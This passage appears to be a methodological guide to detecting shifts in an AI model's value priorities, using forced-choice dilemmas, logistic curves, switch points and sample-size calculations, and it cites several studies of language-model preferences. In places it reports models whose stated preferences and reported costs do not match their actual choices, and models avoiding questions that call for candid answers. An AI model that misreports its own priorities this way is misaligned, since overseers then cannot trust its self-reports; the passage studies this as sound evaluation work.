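In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes published an influential defence of what he called improper linear models, which add up several pieces of information using weights set by a simple rule, such as making them all equal, instead of fitted to data. Dawes showed that these models often predict outcomes about as well as models with fitted weights, and better than expert judgement, as long as each weight has the right sign.

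The same thing happens in the running example. If the two stakes vary independently and by the same amount, the weighted difference before the update (2.0c − 1.5f) correlates at .99 with both the weighted difference after it (2.0c − 1.9f) and the equally weighted difference (c − f). Most dilemmas that favour candour under one set of weights therefore favour it under the others.

This table shows the percentage of candid answers before and after the update for all 16 combinations of stakes:

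| | Feelings stake 0.5 | Feelings stake 1 | Feelings stake 1.5 | Feelings stake 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Candour stake 0.5** | 56 → 51 | 38 → 29 | 22 → 14 | 12 → 6 |
| **Candour stake 1** | 78 → 74 | 62 → 52 | 44 → 30 | 27 → 14 |
| **Candour stake 1.5** | 90 → 89 | 82 → 75 | 68 → 54 | 50 → 31 |
| **Candour stake 2** | 96 → 95 | 92 → 89 | 85 → 76 | 73 → 55 |

The assistant's more frequent answer stays the same in 15 of the 16 dilemmas. In the remaining one, an even split becomes a clear preference for the gentle answer. A tester who recorded only the more frequent answer to each dilemma would find almost no change, even though the weight on feelings has risen by more than a quarter. Counting individual answers shows much more change, with the average share of candid answers falling from 61% to 52%.

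Accurate predictions are poor evidence that the weights are right, as with the diamond prices in John and Edwards's experiment. The old weights would almost always predict the updated assistant's usual answers correctly, so the tester needs to compare the estimated weights themselves, along with their margins of error.

Dawes's result also suggests that some shifts matter little in practice. If most users who share their writing have a lot to lose and are not easily hurt, as in the bottom left of the table, the update changes the assistant's answers by only a few percentage points. It changes many answers if many users are fragile and about to spend a year or more submitting a weak story. To judge whether a shift is important, a tester needs to know which dilemmas resemble the assistant's real conversations.

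### Comparing ratios instead of weights

Weights can grow or shrink together without any change in priorities, as in the earlier example of doubled weights. If both grow by half, the share of candid answers at equal stakes rises from 62% to 68%:

| | Weight on candour | Weight on feelings | Candid answers at equal stakes of 1 | Feelings weight as a share of candour weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% | 0.75 |
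| Both weights grow by half | 3.0 | 2.25 | 68% | 0.75 |
| Both weights halve | 1.0 | 0.75 | 56% | 0.75 |
| After the update | 2.0 | 1.9 | 52% | 0.95 |

In the second row, the weight on feelings has risen by 0.75, nearly twice as much as in the actual update, but the ratio is the same. In the third row, candid answers become less frequent, as they do after the update, but only because the choices have become more random. The ratio distinguishes both cases from the real shift. It becomes unreliable if the weight on candour is close to zero, and the tester should then use another value as the standard.

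This problem is practical as well as mathematical. Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. both found that more capable models had stronger preferences, so an update that makes an assistant more capable may also increase all its weights. The gap of 7.10 in Grok-4's strengths may partly reflect more decisive behaviour across all its values.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates to express how much of one good a model would give up for another. They fitted a curve, U = a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of N units of each good, and found the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Multiplying every utility by the same number wouldn't change this exchange rate. They note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

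### Separating weights from beliefs

A choice also depends on what the assistant believes. If an update makes it expect writers to be more easily hurt, the assistant will give gentler answers even if the weights it gives its values stay the same. Stating the stakes in the dilemma reduces this problem, but in many realistic cases the assistant has to estimate them.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with this by measuring beliefs separately. They gave models patient information from four medical domains, including diabetes and childhood fever, and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

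They assumed that each choice depends on three penalties: one for diagnosing a healthy patient (a false positive), one for missing an illness (a false negative) and one for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty for a diagnosis is (1 − p) times the false-positive penalty, and the expected penalty for ruling the illness out is p times the false-negative penalty. Someone who counts a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm should therefore prefer diagnosing the illness to ruling it out when p is above 20%. The researchers used the stated probabilities to find the penalties that best accounted for the choices. They compared only ratios of penalties, because multiplying the penalties and the amount of randomness by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

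The researchers also asked each model what cost ratios it would use, and compared how often the reported and fitted costs led to the decision the model had actually made:

| Model | Decisions matching reported costs | Decisions matching fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

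The fitted costs have an advantage because they are estimated from the same decisions they are tested on, but with only three costs to fit, the advantage is small. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the difference is far too large for this to be the main explanation. The reported ratios also tended to be exaggerated, especially the ratio of the cost of a missed illness to that of a false alarm. In Dawes's terms, only large errors in the weights would change so many decisions.

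In some domains, the models deferred almost every decision, so their choices revealed little about how they weighed the two kinds of error. Including a probability in the prompt made them more decisive and raised the implied penalty for deferring. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating the uncertainty changed the models' effective preferences as well as the information they had. A tester should therefore keep the form of the dilemma fixed when comparing two versions of an assistant.

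### Choices the model has to carry out

Choosing between two descriptions has no consequences for a model, so its answers may be another kind of self-report. Wang and colleagues had their models do the task they chose. In one experiment, the models picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, they picked one of two professional tasks and began work on it. The researchers cut these answers off after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) to save money, but the models were not told about this limit before they chose.

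The researchers also varied the size of a task. A model might choose whether to convert 20 or 40 temperatures, or whether to write 20 or 40 crossword clues. They fitted a logistic curve to how often models chose the shorter version as the tasks grew longer. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative.

The researchers had the models label 514 questions on 15 features and fitted a coefficient for each level of each feature. Models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one at the feature's reference level. An assistant might therefore answer candidly whenever it has to answer but still avoid questions that call for candour, and a test that always gives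 it a story to assess would not detect that avoidance.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the models agreed only moderately on the labels (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), and because questions with unwelcome answers may differ from others in ways that no label covers. Wang and colleagues also measured unwelcomeness in broad levels such as "low" and "high", so their coefficient is not a weight per unit of hurt.

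### Allowing the answers "equal" and "depends"

Forced choices can make weak preferences look firm. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends". They used the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, left out the neutral answers, and compared each model's stated ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices.

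| Questions about named values | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher for many models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When neutral answers were available, the models used them for between 48% and 100% of the questions about named values. The remaining comparisons, on which a model had a definite view, matched its choices better. The low correlations Chiu and colleagues found may therefore come partly from forcing models to rank values they had no general order for. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

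Discarding neutral answers is risky for a tester looking for a small shift. An assistant is most likely to answer "equal" when a dilemma is close to even, and those dilemmas contain the most information about the weights. An update that only made the assistant say "depends" more often would change which dilemmas were left, and could move the estimates even if its priorities stayed the same.

For estimating weights, it's usually better to force the choice and sample it repeatedly, because indifference then shows up as a split close to 50%. The tester can also run a second set of conversations that allow neutral answers and track how often the assistant gives them. The second set matters if the assistant would normally avoid the choice, for example by giving a candid assessment in very gentle words.

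### Priorities that depend on the situation

An average weight can hide a shift that occurs in only one kind of situation. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) studies how situations affect choices by changing one detail of a dilemma at a time. It uses 23 general questions about principles and several concrete versions of each. The probability of following a principle differed between the general and concrete questions by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper leaves Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of this comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

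In one example, GPT agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to make a car swerve and hit one person instead of five, but not to make it swerve and hit two instead of five. Gu and colleagues describe this as a switch from one moral principle to another. Fixed weights could produce the same answers, because the number of people hit by swerving differs. If each life saved counts for 1 and each death caused by swerving counts for 3, then swerving scores 5 − 3 = 2 when it kills one person and 5 − 6 = −1 when it kills two.

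Another pair of dilemmas is harder to explain this way. GPT chose the more attractive partner for a man called Peter and the partner with the higher income for a woman called Kate, although the options' looks and incomes were the same in both cases. Here the weights, or at least the standing lean, seem to depend on the situation. When asked for its reasons, GPT did not mention gender.

To measure a context-specific priority, the tester adds an interaction term to the logistic model, which lets a weight differ between situations:

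P(candid) = σ(C·c − (F + D·g)·f + b + h·g).

Here g is 1 if the user mentions a bereavement and 0 if not. D is how much this adds to the weight on feelings, and h is how much it changes the standing lean. If the weight is 1.5 in ordinary conversations and 1.9 when the user mentions a bereavement, F is 1.5 and D is 0.4. If a bereavement comes up in only one conversation in ten, the average weight is 1.54, so a single estimate for all conversations would hardly differ from the ordinary weight.

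The term h is necessary because an assistant might become gentler with bereaved users regardless of how much the feedback would hurt. A new lean like this can look the same as a heavier weight at a single stake, so the tester has to use every combination of stakes in every context. If the weight on candour might also change, it needs its own interaction term, and the tester should again compare ratios.

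Chiu and colleagues compared dilemmas in which a value concerned a human with dilemmas in which it concerned another AI. Averaged over ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher when it concerned humans, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher when it concerned AIs. These differences could reflect context-specific priorities, but the study did not vary the stakes independently of the context. A leak of someone's medical records is a bigger loss of privacy than a leak of a program's settings, so the stakes may account for some of the difference.

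The drawback of crossing is that the number of combinations, or cells, grows quickly:

| Design | Cells | Questions, at ten per cell |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of values, 16 combinations of stakes, both orders | 32 | 320 |
| The same in 5 contexts | 160 | 1,600 |
| The same in every combination of 5 yes-or-no features | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| All 120 pairs of 16 values, in 5 contexts | 19,200 | 192,000 |

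Comparing two versions of the assistant doubles these figures, and a small shift may need more than ten answers per cell. The tester can reduce the number of questions by leaving out most lopsided combinations and by using the fitted model to pool answers across cells instead of estimating each cell separately. The tester can also screen many contexts with a few near-even dilemmas and run the full set of stakes only where the choices change. Screening will miss a context in which a heavier weight on feelings and a lean towards candour cancel out at the stakes in those few dilemmas, so the screening set should include at least two different levels of stakes for feelings.

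## Varying the stakes to find where the choice switches

A tester can hold one stake fixed and raise the other in steps, instead of spreading questions over many combinations of stakes. The dilemmas in this graded trade-off differ only in how long harsh feedback would upset the user: half a week, then a week, then a week and a half. The user always stands to lose a year to pointless submissions (a candour stake of 1). The assistant mostly gives the candid answer at the low steps and the gentle one at the high steps, and its switch point lies in between.

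To estimate the switch point, the tester asks about each step many times and fits a logistic curve to the answers. With s for the switch point, the formula for the running example becomes

P(candid) = σ(F·(s − f)), where s = (C·c + b) / F.

The fit produces two numbers, s and F. F is the slope of the curve and measures how quickly the choices change as the stake passes the switch point.

The update moves the switch point from 1.33 to 1.05. With steps of 0.5, a tester who noted only the usual answer at each step would place the switch point between 1 and 1.5 both before and after, and miss the shift. Steps of 0.25 would reveal it, because the usual answer at 1.25 changes from candid to gentle. Fitting a curve can reveal the shift even with steps of 0.5, because it also uses changes that don't reverse the usual answer, such as the fall from 62% to 52% at a stake of 1.

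Experiments with people often fill in some of a participant's choices automatically. In *I Choose For You* (2026), participants saw a list of choices in which an amount rose from row to row, and clicking on one row filled in all the others. This guarantees exactly one switch point per person, so researchers can't tell whether someone's choices would have gone back and forth. Asking an assistant "At what point would you switch?" has the same drawback, and the answer is a self-report. Asking about each step separately can reveal choices that go back and forth.

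### The price of an hour's wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) gave graded trade-offs to six language models acting as a user's assistant. In one, the user could wait 60 minutes longer for an appointment in return for a refund. The refund rose from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, increasing by the same percentage each time, and each model answered five times at every step. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the answers and defined the model's price for the wait as the refund it accepted half the time. They repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamples of the answers to see how much the price varied.

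Most models had a sharp boundary between refusing and accepting, and the resampling suggested small errors. GPT-4o's price was €5.32, give or take €0.30. Small changes to the prompt mattered much more:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €5.32 | €1.82 | €11.09 | €7.95 |
| The user asks in the first person | €2.49 | €4.41 | €6.74 | €2.93 |
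| The model reasons before answering | €3.23 | €1.51 | €10.50 | €0.55 |

The update in the running example lowers the switch point by 21%, which is less than the effect of the first-person wording on any of these four models. The resampling error covers only the randomness of answers to one prompt, so it doesn't include the effect of wording. This is another reason to keep the wording the same before and after an update, and preferably to repeat the ladder with several wordings.

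Cedro and colleagues also found that most of the models sometimes turned down free money, such as €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes. When asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious. Some also tended to refuse rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. A ladder is therefore safer if it starts slightly above zero and avoids round numbers. Some ladders had no switch point within their range. For example, Mixtral refused every reward for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance.

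The steps can be words instead of numbers. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) sets points in a game against pain, and describes the pain either on a scale of 1 to 10 or with eight labels from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The labels have an order but no defined distance between them, so the tester can tell only which two labels the switch point lies between.

### Placing the next question near the switch point

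Near-even dilemmas reveal the most, so adaptive procedures use earlier answers to choose the next question. In a staircase, which *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (2020) describes as the most common kind, each answer raises or lowers the next question's stake by one step. In the running example, the tester would raise the feelings stake after a candid answer and lower it after a gentle one, and the questions would soon stay close to the switch point. QUEST, a more elaborate procedure, uses all the answers so far to pick the level most likely to be the threshold (*Learning to Observe*, 2019).

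The logistic model shows how much this saves. Suppose the tester wants the measured change in the switch point, whose true size is 0.28, to have a typical error of 0.1:

| Where the questions go | Questions for each version | Typical error in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| All exactly at the switch point | 290 | Slope unknown |
| Half where 75% of answers are candid, half where 25% are | 385 | 11% |
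| Seven equal steps from 0 to 3 | 480 | 9% |
| Seven equal steps from 0 to 6 | 900 | 8% |

The first two rows are ideals that an adaptive procedure can only approach, because the tester doesn't know the switch point in advance. A well-chosen fixed ladder needs about two thirds more questions than the best possible adaptive procedure, and a ladder twice as wide needs about three times as many.

A steeper curve also reduces the number of questions needed to find the switch point. If all N questions are asked at the switch point, the estimate's typical error is 2/(F√N), so doubling the slope gives the same error with a quarter of the questions. In a study of human senses, *Galvanic vestibular stimulation produces cross-modal improvements in visual thresholds* (2021), 50 trials per threshold were enough for vision, where the curves were typically steeper, while 100 were used for hearing.

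Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022) showed in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* that choosing questions adaptively biases the estimates, especially of the slope, when there are few answers. The bias disappears with enough answers. A tester who used a short staircase on one version of the assistant and a fixed ladder on the other could mistake this bias for a changed weight.

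A compromise is to find the switch point roughly with a staircase, then give both versions the same fixed questions around it, including a few easy ones. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes something similar, in which language models decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall. The possible gain ranged from half to three times the possible loss. Most gambles were close enough to be informative, but the set included some easy ones.

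For short dilemmas, an adaptive procedure may not save enough to be worth the trouble. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) paid about $924 for roughly 420,000 forced choices from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. At that rate, 900 questions cost about $2. Adaptive procedures are more useful when each question is a long conversation, or when the tester needs switch points for hundreds of combinations of values and contexts.

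### Telling a changed weight from a changed lean

A shift in one switch point is not enough to identify its cause, because a new standing lean of −0.42 would lower the switch point as much as the heavier weight on feelings does. The slope can help distinguish the two, since the heavier weight raises it from 1.5 to 1.9 and the new lean does not change it. But the slope also rises if all the assistant's choices become less random, so a second ladder is more reliable.

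The second ladder uses a different level of the fixed stake. Here the candour stake is 2, or two years of pointless submissions:

| | Switch point with a candour stake of 1 | Switch point with a candour stake of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Weight on feelings rises to 1.9 | 1.05 | 2.11 |
| Standing lean moves to −0.42 | 1.05 | 2.39 |
| Weight on candour falls to 1.58 | 1.05 | 2.11 |

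The heavier weight on feelings multiplies both switch points by 0.79, because F divides every term in the formula for s. The new lean lowers both by 0.28, because b enters the formula as b/F, which does not depend on the candour stake.

A lighter weight on candour has the same effect on these switch points as a heavier weight on feelings, because both raise the ratio of the weights from 0.75 to 0.95. The tester can calculate this ratio directly from two ladders:

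F/C = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

After the heavier weight, this is 1/(2.11 − 1.05), or about 0.95. After the new lean, it is 1/(2.39 − 1.05), or 0.75 as before. A third ladder would show whether the switch point rises in a straight line with the candour stake. If it doesn't, the stakes may not count in proportion to their size, and the simple rule about factors and amounts no longer holds.

Separating the two explanations takes more questions than detecting a shift. If the change in each switch point has a typical error of 0.1, the estimated change in b/F has an error of about 0.22 with candour stakes of 1 and 2, which is too large to identify a change of 0.28 with any confidence. With candour stakes of 0.5 and 2, the error falls to about 0.14, so the two stakes should be set far apart.

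### Curves that turn back

This assumes that the assistant's choices move in one direction as the stake rises. Ajayi and colleagues tested that assumption with 100 ladders of seven steps each. They started from outcomes in the "Utility Engineering" experiments, such as "A human is happy for ten minutes", and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. MINT Lab's slides about the experiment, *Incoherent Values?*, show a happiness ladder that runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life, always for ten minutes.

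Human reviewers marked 35 of the original 146 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each ladder's steps were in the right order and changed only the intended property. 100 ladders passed all its tests, but the test of whether only the intended property changed was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed that test outright, and the researchers counted another 115 with inconclusive results as passing it.

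Each model compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements from other topics. It made each comparison 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven steps over one fixed statement. A curve passed the strict test if it never fell from one step to the next. A more lenient measure tested for a statistically significant rising trend.

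| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 74% | 90% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Size didn't help consistently, since Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Over all 16 configurations, 59.5% of curves never fell. Yet when models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time. Their preference for more happiness over less didn't always carry over to choices where the alternative was something different, such as saving an alligator.

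The results look much better on the softer measures. The best-fitting curve that moved in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in the choice rates on average, though a steadily falling curve could also score 100% on this measure. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a logistic model to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and used it to predict the other 20%. It had a slope for the step and a separate constant for each fixed statement. Its predictions correctly ranked a trial in which the AI chose the ladder statement above one in which it didn't 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% after the researchers shuffled the steps. So the AI models did respond to the steps, with local reversals.

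A model can also score too well on the strict test. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% throughout passes because it never falls, even though it has no switch point. With reasoning, 80% of Opus 4.6's curves never fell but only 58% had a significant rising trend, so at least 22% passed without detectably rising. Reasoning lowered the share of rising trends in every model in the table. Some of reasoning's apparent benefit may come from models giving the same answer at every step.

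### How much of the failure is noise

A curve fails if it dips even slightly at any of its six steps. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps didn't fall. Even a perfectly stable chooser can fail this test often. If the assistant in the running example kept the same weights and answered 20 times at each of seven levels from 0 to 3, fewer than half of its curves would move in one direction throughout.

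That calculation assumes that the answers vary independently, which is doubtful at temperature 0. If a model gives the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, 20 trials amount to two answers, one for each order. Randomness would then explain few of the dips, and the significance test would overstate the evidence for a trend because it counts all 20 trials as independent. Ajayi and colleagues define several relevant checks, including how often a dip is too large to be chance, but they don't report the results, so it's unclear how many of the failed curves have serious reversals.

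Wording could cause dips that repetition doesn't remove. The fourth step of each ladder is the original statement and the others are rewrites. On the happiness ladder, the original is much shorter and plainer than its neighbours, and one of the two dips in GLM-4.5's comparison with the alligator falls between the third and fourth steps. The researchers warn that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps. But this can't fully explain the dips, because even if every mistake in the direct comparisons had involved neighbouring steps, models would have ordered neighbours correctly about 90% of the time.

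Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all topics equally, whereas the pass rate without reasoning ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. But those topics had only three and four ladders, respectively, and religion, the second-worst topic, had one. Noise also has more effect when a choice is close to even, so it may affect some topics more than others.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, provide better evidence that some inconsistency is real, because they read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers. They had five models decide which of two moral violations was worse, in 60 sets of choices covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation for each model. In 36 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the moral principles, but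 only 8 sets had a probability of at least 90% for every one of those answers. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. The models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for models that reason.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged the probabilities over severity and order. Four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but for three of them it matched none of the rankings in their separate sets. Averaging can also produce a false switch point. If the assistant switches at a feelings stake of 0.5 when the candid reply comes first and at 2 when it comes second, pooling the answers may give a switch point near 1.25, which is wrong for both orders. The tester should fit the two orders separately before combining them.

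### When there may be no switch point

A dip in the curve can reflect a cycle of choices, in which a model chooses a mild happiness over the alligator, the alligator over a stronger happiness, and the stronger happiness over the mild one. The cycle is incoherent only if each choice expresses a preference, and a forced choice always produces an answer, even when the model has no preference.

Philosophers have an argument, called the small-improvement argument, that is meant to show such cases exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, just as adding a gram tips a balanced scale. But the improved legal career doesn't seem to beat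 it, so the argument's conclusion is that neither of the original careers is better and they aren't equal either.

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes preferences as insensitive to mild sweetening when someone has no preference between A and B, prefers a slightly improved A (A+) to A, and still has no preference between A+ and B. Economists call such preferences incomplete because they leave some pairs of options unranked.

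An assistant could be in this position when candour and sparing someone's feelings are closely matched. It would clearly favour candour when the hurt is slight and gentleness when the hurt is severe, but in between there would be a range where neither answer is better. A little more hurt within that range wouldn't decide between them. If the tester forces a choice there, the assistant has to use some other basis, such as picking the first option or the more familiar phrase, so dips in that part of the curve would not contradict its preferences.

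Ajayi and colleagues report that their models chose decisively, with rates close to 0 or 1. They reversed the order of the options, so a tendency to pick the first one can't explain this. But at temperature 0 a model can give the same answer every time even if it only slightly favors that answer, so the rates don't show that it had a firm preference.

Other experiments show that models readily rank options even when there may be no order among them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that earlier results on how a model values lives in different countries did not replicate once the model was given the option of answering that it was indifferent. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models compared two bundles of goods using a list of someone's preferences. Two models were always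 right when the list settled the comparison, but when it didn't, they almost always picked a bundle instead of giving the correct answer, "can't decide". The test concerned another person's preferences, but models could also invent an order for their own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reject the small-improvement argument because they think that one option is better, or the two are equal, and we can't tell which. Others blame vagueness in words like "better", or hold that the options are comparable in a fourth way, which Ruth Chang calls being "on a par". *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument works only for someone who already has a reason to give up completeness before transitivity (the requirement that preferences never form a circle). A tester faces the same ambiguity, because a curve with dips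 could come from incomplete preferences or from complete ones that contradict each other.

Raising one stake slightly can test whether an apparent switch point is real. If the assistant chooses candour half the time at that point, raising the candour stake by 0.2 should increase candid answers to 60%, while raising the feelings stake by 0.2 instead should reduce them to 43%. If the share of candid answers doesn't change across a few hundred answers to each version, the tester has probably found a range of stakes over which the assistant's choices stay the same, and should report both ends of that range instead of a single point.

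### What a shift in choices means without a settled preference

An assistant's choice frequencies can change measurably even if it has no settled preference. If it used to give the candid answer to 50% of writers in some situation and now gives it to 36%, its users receive different feedback, whether or not it ever had a definite preference between the answers. It is still an open question what changed inside the assistant to produce the new frequencies.

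Kaivanto's *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016) treats incomplete preferences as the set of all coherent, complete rankings compatible with them. In the running example, the assistant might accept any weight on feelings from 1.3 to 1.7. With a candour stake of 1, every acceptable weight favours candour when the feelings stake is below 1.18 and gentleness when it is above 1.54. Between those two values, some acceptable weights favour candour and others favour gentleness.

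Suppose the assistant picks one of these weights at random each time it chooses. It would give the candid answer 75% of the time at a stake of 1.25, 50% at 1.33 and 25% at 1.43. The tester would see an ordinary smooth curve with a switch point of 1.33, even though the assistant has no preference there. If an update moved the acceptable weights up by 0.4, to between 1.7 and 2.1, the unsettled range would move to between 0.95 and 1.18. This would be a real shift in the assistant's priorities, and the fitted switch point would reflect it.

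However, an update could leave the acceptable weights alone and change only how the assistant picks among them. If the assistant began settling every close case in favour of gentleness, the fitted switch point would fall to about 1.18, even though gentleness counted for no more than before in its view of what is acceptable. We can't distinguish these explanations using forced choices alone.

A second ladder that allows the answer "neither is better" might show whether an update changed the assistant's priorities or only how it settles close cases. If the assistant gives that answer over the same range of stakes before and after the update, but its forced choices change, the update has probably changed how it settles close cases. If the range moves, its priorities have probably moved too. This method works only if the assistant gives the neutral answer when it applies. Models almost never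 gave it when comparing bundles of goods, but those that Mahajan and colleagues tested gave neutral answers to about half or more of the questions about named values. The tester should therefore first check, on clearly lopsided cases, that the assistant doesn't give the neutral answer everywhere.

Incomplete preferences also change what counts as an accurate self-report. If the assistant accepts any weight on feelings from 1.3 to 1.7, then an accurate answer with candour at 100 is the range from 65 to 85. A report of exactly 75 would match the fitted curve but would be more precise than the assistant's priorities are.

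## Separating a real shift from noise

A share of candid answers or a switch point comes out slightly differently each time a tester measures it, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Before attributing a difference to an update, the tester needs to know how large a difference chance alone produces, and to rule out anything else that changed between the two measurements. The work goes in this order:

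1. Fix the dilemmas, the scoring and the smallest shift that would matter, before seeing any answers from the new version.
2. Run a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the unchanged old version.
3. Ask both versions the same items under the same conditions.
4. Analyse the differences item by item.
5. Report the shift with its margin of error or, if there is no detectable shift, how large a shift could have gone unseen.

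### How much an unchanged model varies

The true difference in a null test is zero, so any difference the tester measures is noise. Suppose the old assistant answers 100 dilemmas with equal stakes of 1, then another 100. Its probability of a candid answer is 62% throughout, but the share of candid answers will typically differ between the two samples by about 7 percentage points. About one null test in six will produce a gap of at least 10 points, which is as large as the real fall from 62% to 52%. With 400 answers per sample, the typical difference is 3.4 points.

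In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran a null test on a judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge scored two samples from the same model, so being too harsh or too lenient could not create an average difference between them. Over 220 prompts, the average scores differed by 0.05 on a seven-point scale, and the interval around that difference included zero.

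As a second null test, Kaplan ran the unchanged model through a faster method of generating text that, in theory, leaves the probability of every output the same. The test revealed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. A tester can similarly run the old assistant on the software that serves the new one.

Two samples taken minutes apart don't show how much a hosted model's answers vary over weeks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated identical prompts between three days and four weeks later. Individual answers matched 97.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model's average stance moved by no more than 0.007 on a scale from −1 to +1, so most disagreements cancelled out.

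### Sample size for the running example

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a shift of a given size. For two shares, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent choices needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means one test in five would miss the shift. The unrounded shares in the running example are 62.2% and 52.5%, so the test requires about 400 choices per version. Raising the power to 90% would require about 540.

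This assumes that every choice is independent. If a tester writes several paraphrases of each dilemma, the assistant's answers to them tend to change together, so each new paraphrase adds less information than a new dilemma would. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of answers needed. With m paraphrases per dilemma and a correlation of ρ between them, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

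Six paraphrases with a correlation of 0.4 give a design effect of 3.

| Rise in the weight on feelings | Candid answers before and after | Independent choices per version | Choices per version with a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62.2% → 52.5% | 400 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 62.2% → 57.4% | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.1 | 62.2% → 59.9% | 6,600 | 19,800 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many choices. Using better dilemmas is often an easier way to gain statistical power than collecting more choices. For example, in a dilemma with a candour stake of 1.5 and a feelings stake of 2, the full update lowers the share of candid answers from 50% to 31%, and about 100 independent choices per version are enough to detect the drop.

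The 1,200 choices in the first row could come from 200 dilemmas, each asked in six wordings. Asking 400 different dilemmas once each would give the same power with a third as many answers, but it would reveal less about the effect of wording. Ignoring the correlation between answers to the same dilemma makes the results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error, a design effect of about nine.

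A null test can't be used to estimate the design effect of a real shift. When the model hasn't changed, the differences between two samples are independent across paraphrases. They become correlated among paraphrases of the same dilemma when an update affects some dilemmas more than others. The tester therefore has to calculate the margin of error from the actual comparison, for example by repeatedly resampling whole dilemmas with all their paraphrases.

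### Comparing the two versions item by item

Some dilemmas draw candid answers far more often than others. In the 16 combinations of stakes used earlier, the old assistant's share of candid answers ranged from 12% to 96%. If a tester compares only the two overall averages, this spread counts as noise. Subtracting the old share from the new one for each dilemma removes the spread and leaves only the variation in the shift between dilemmas.

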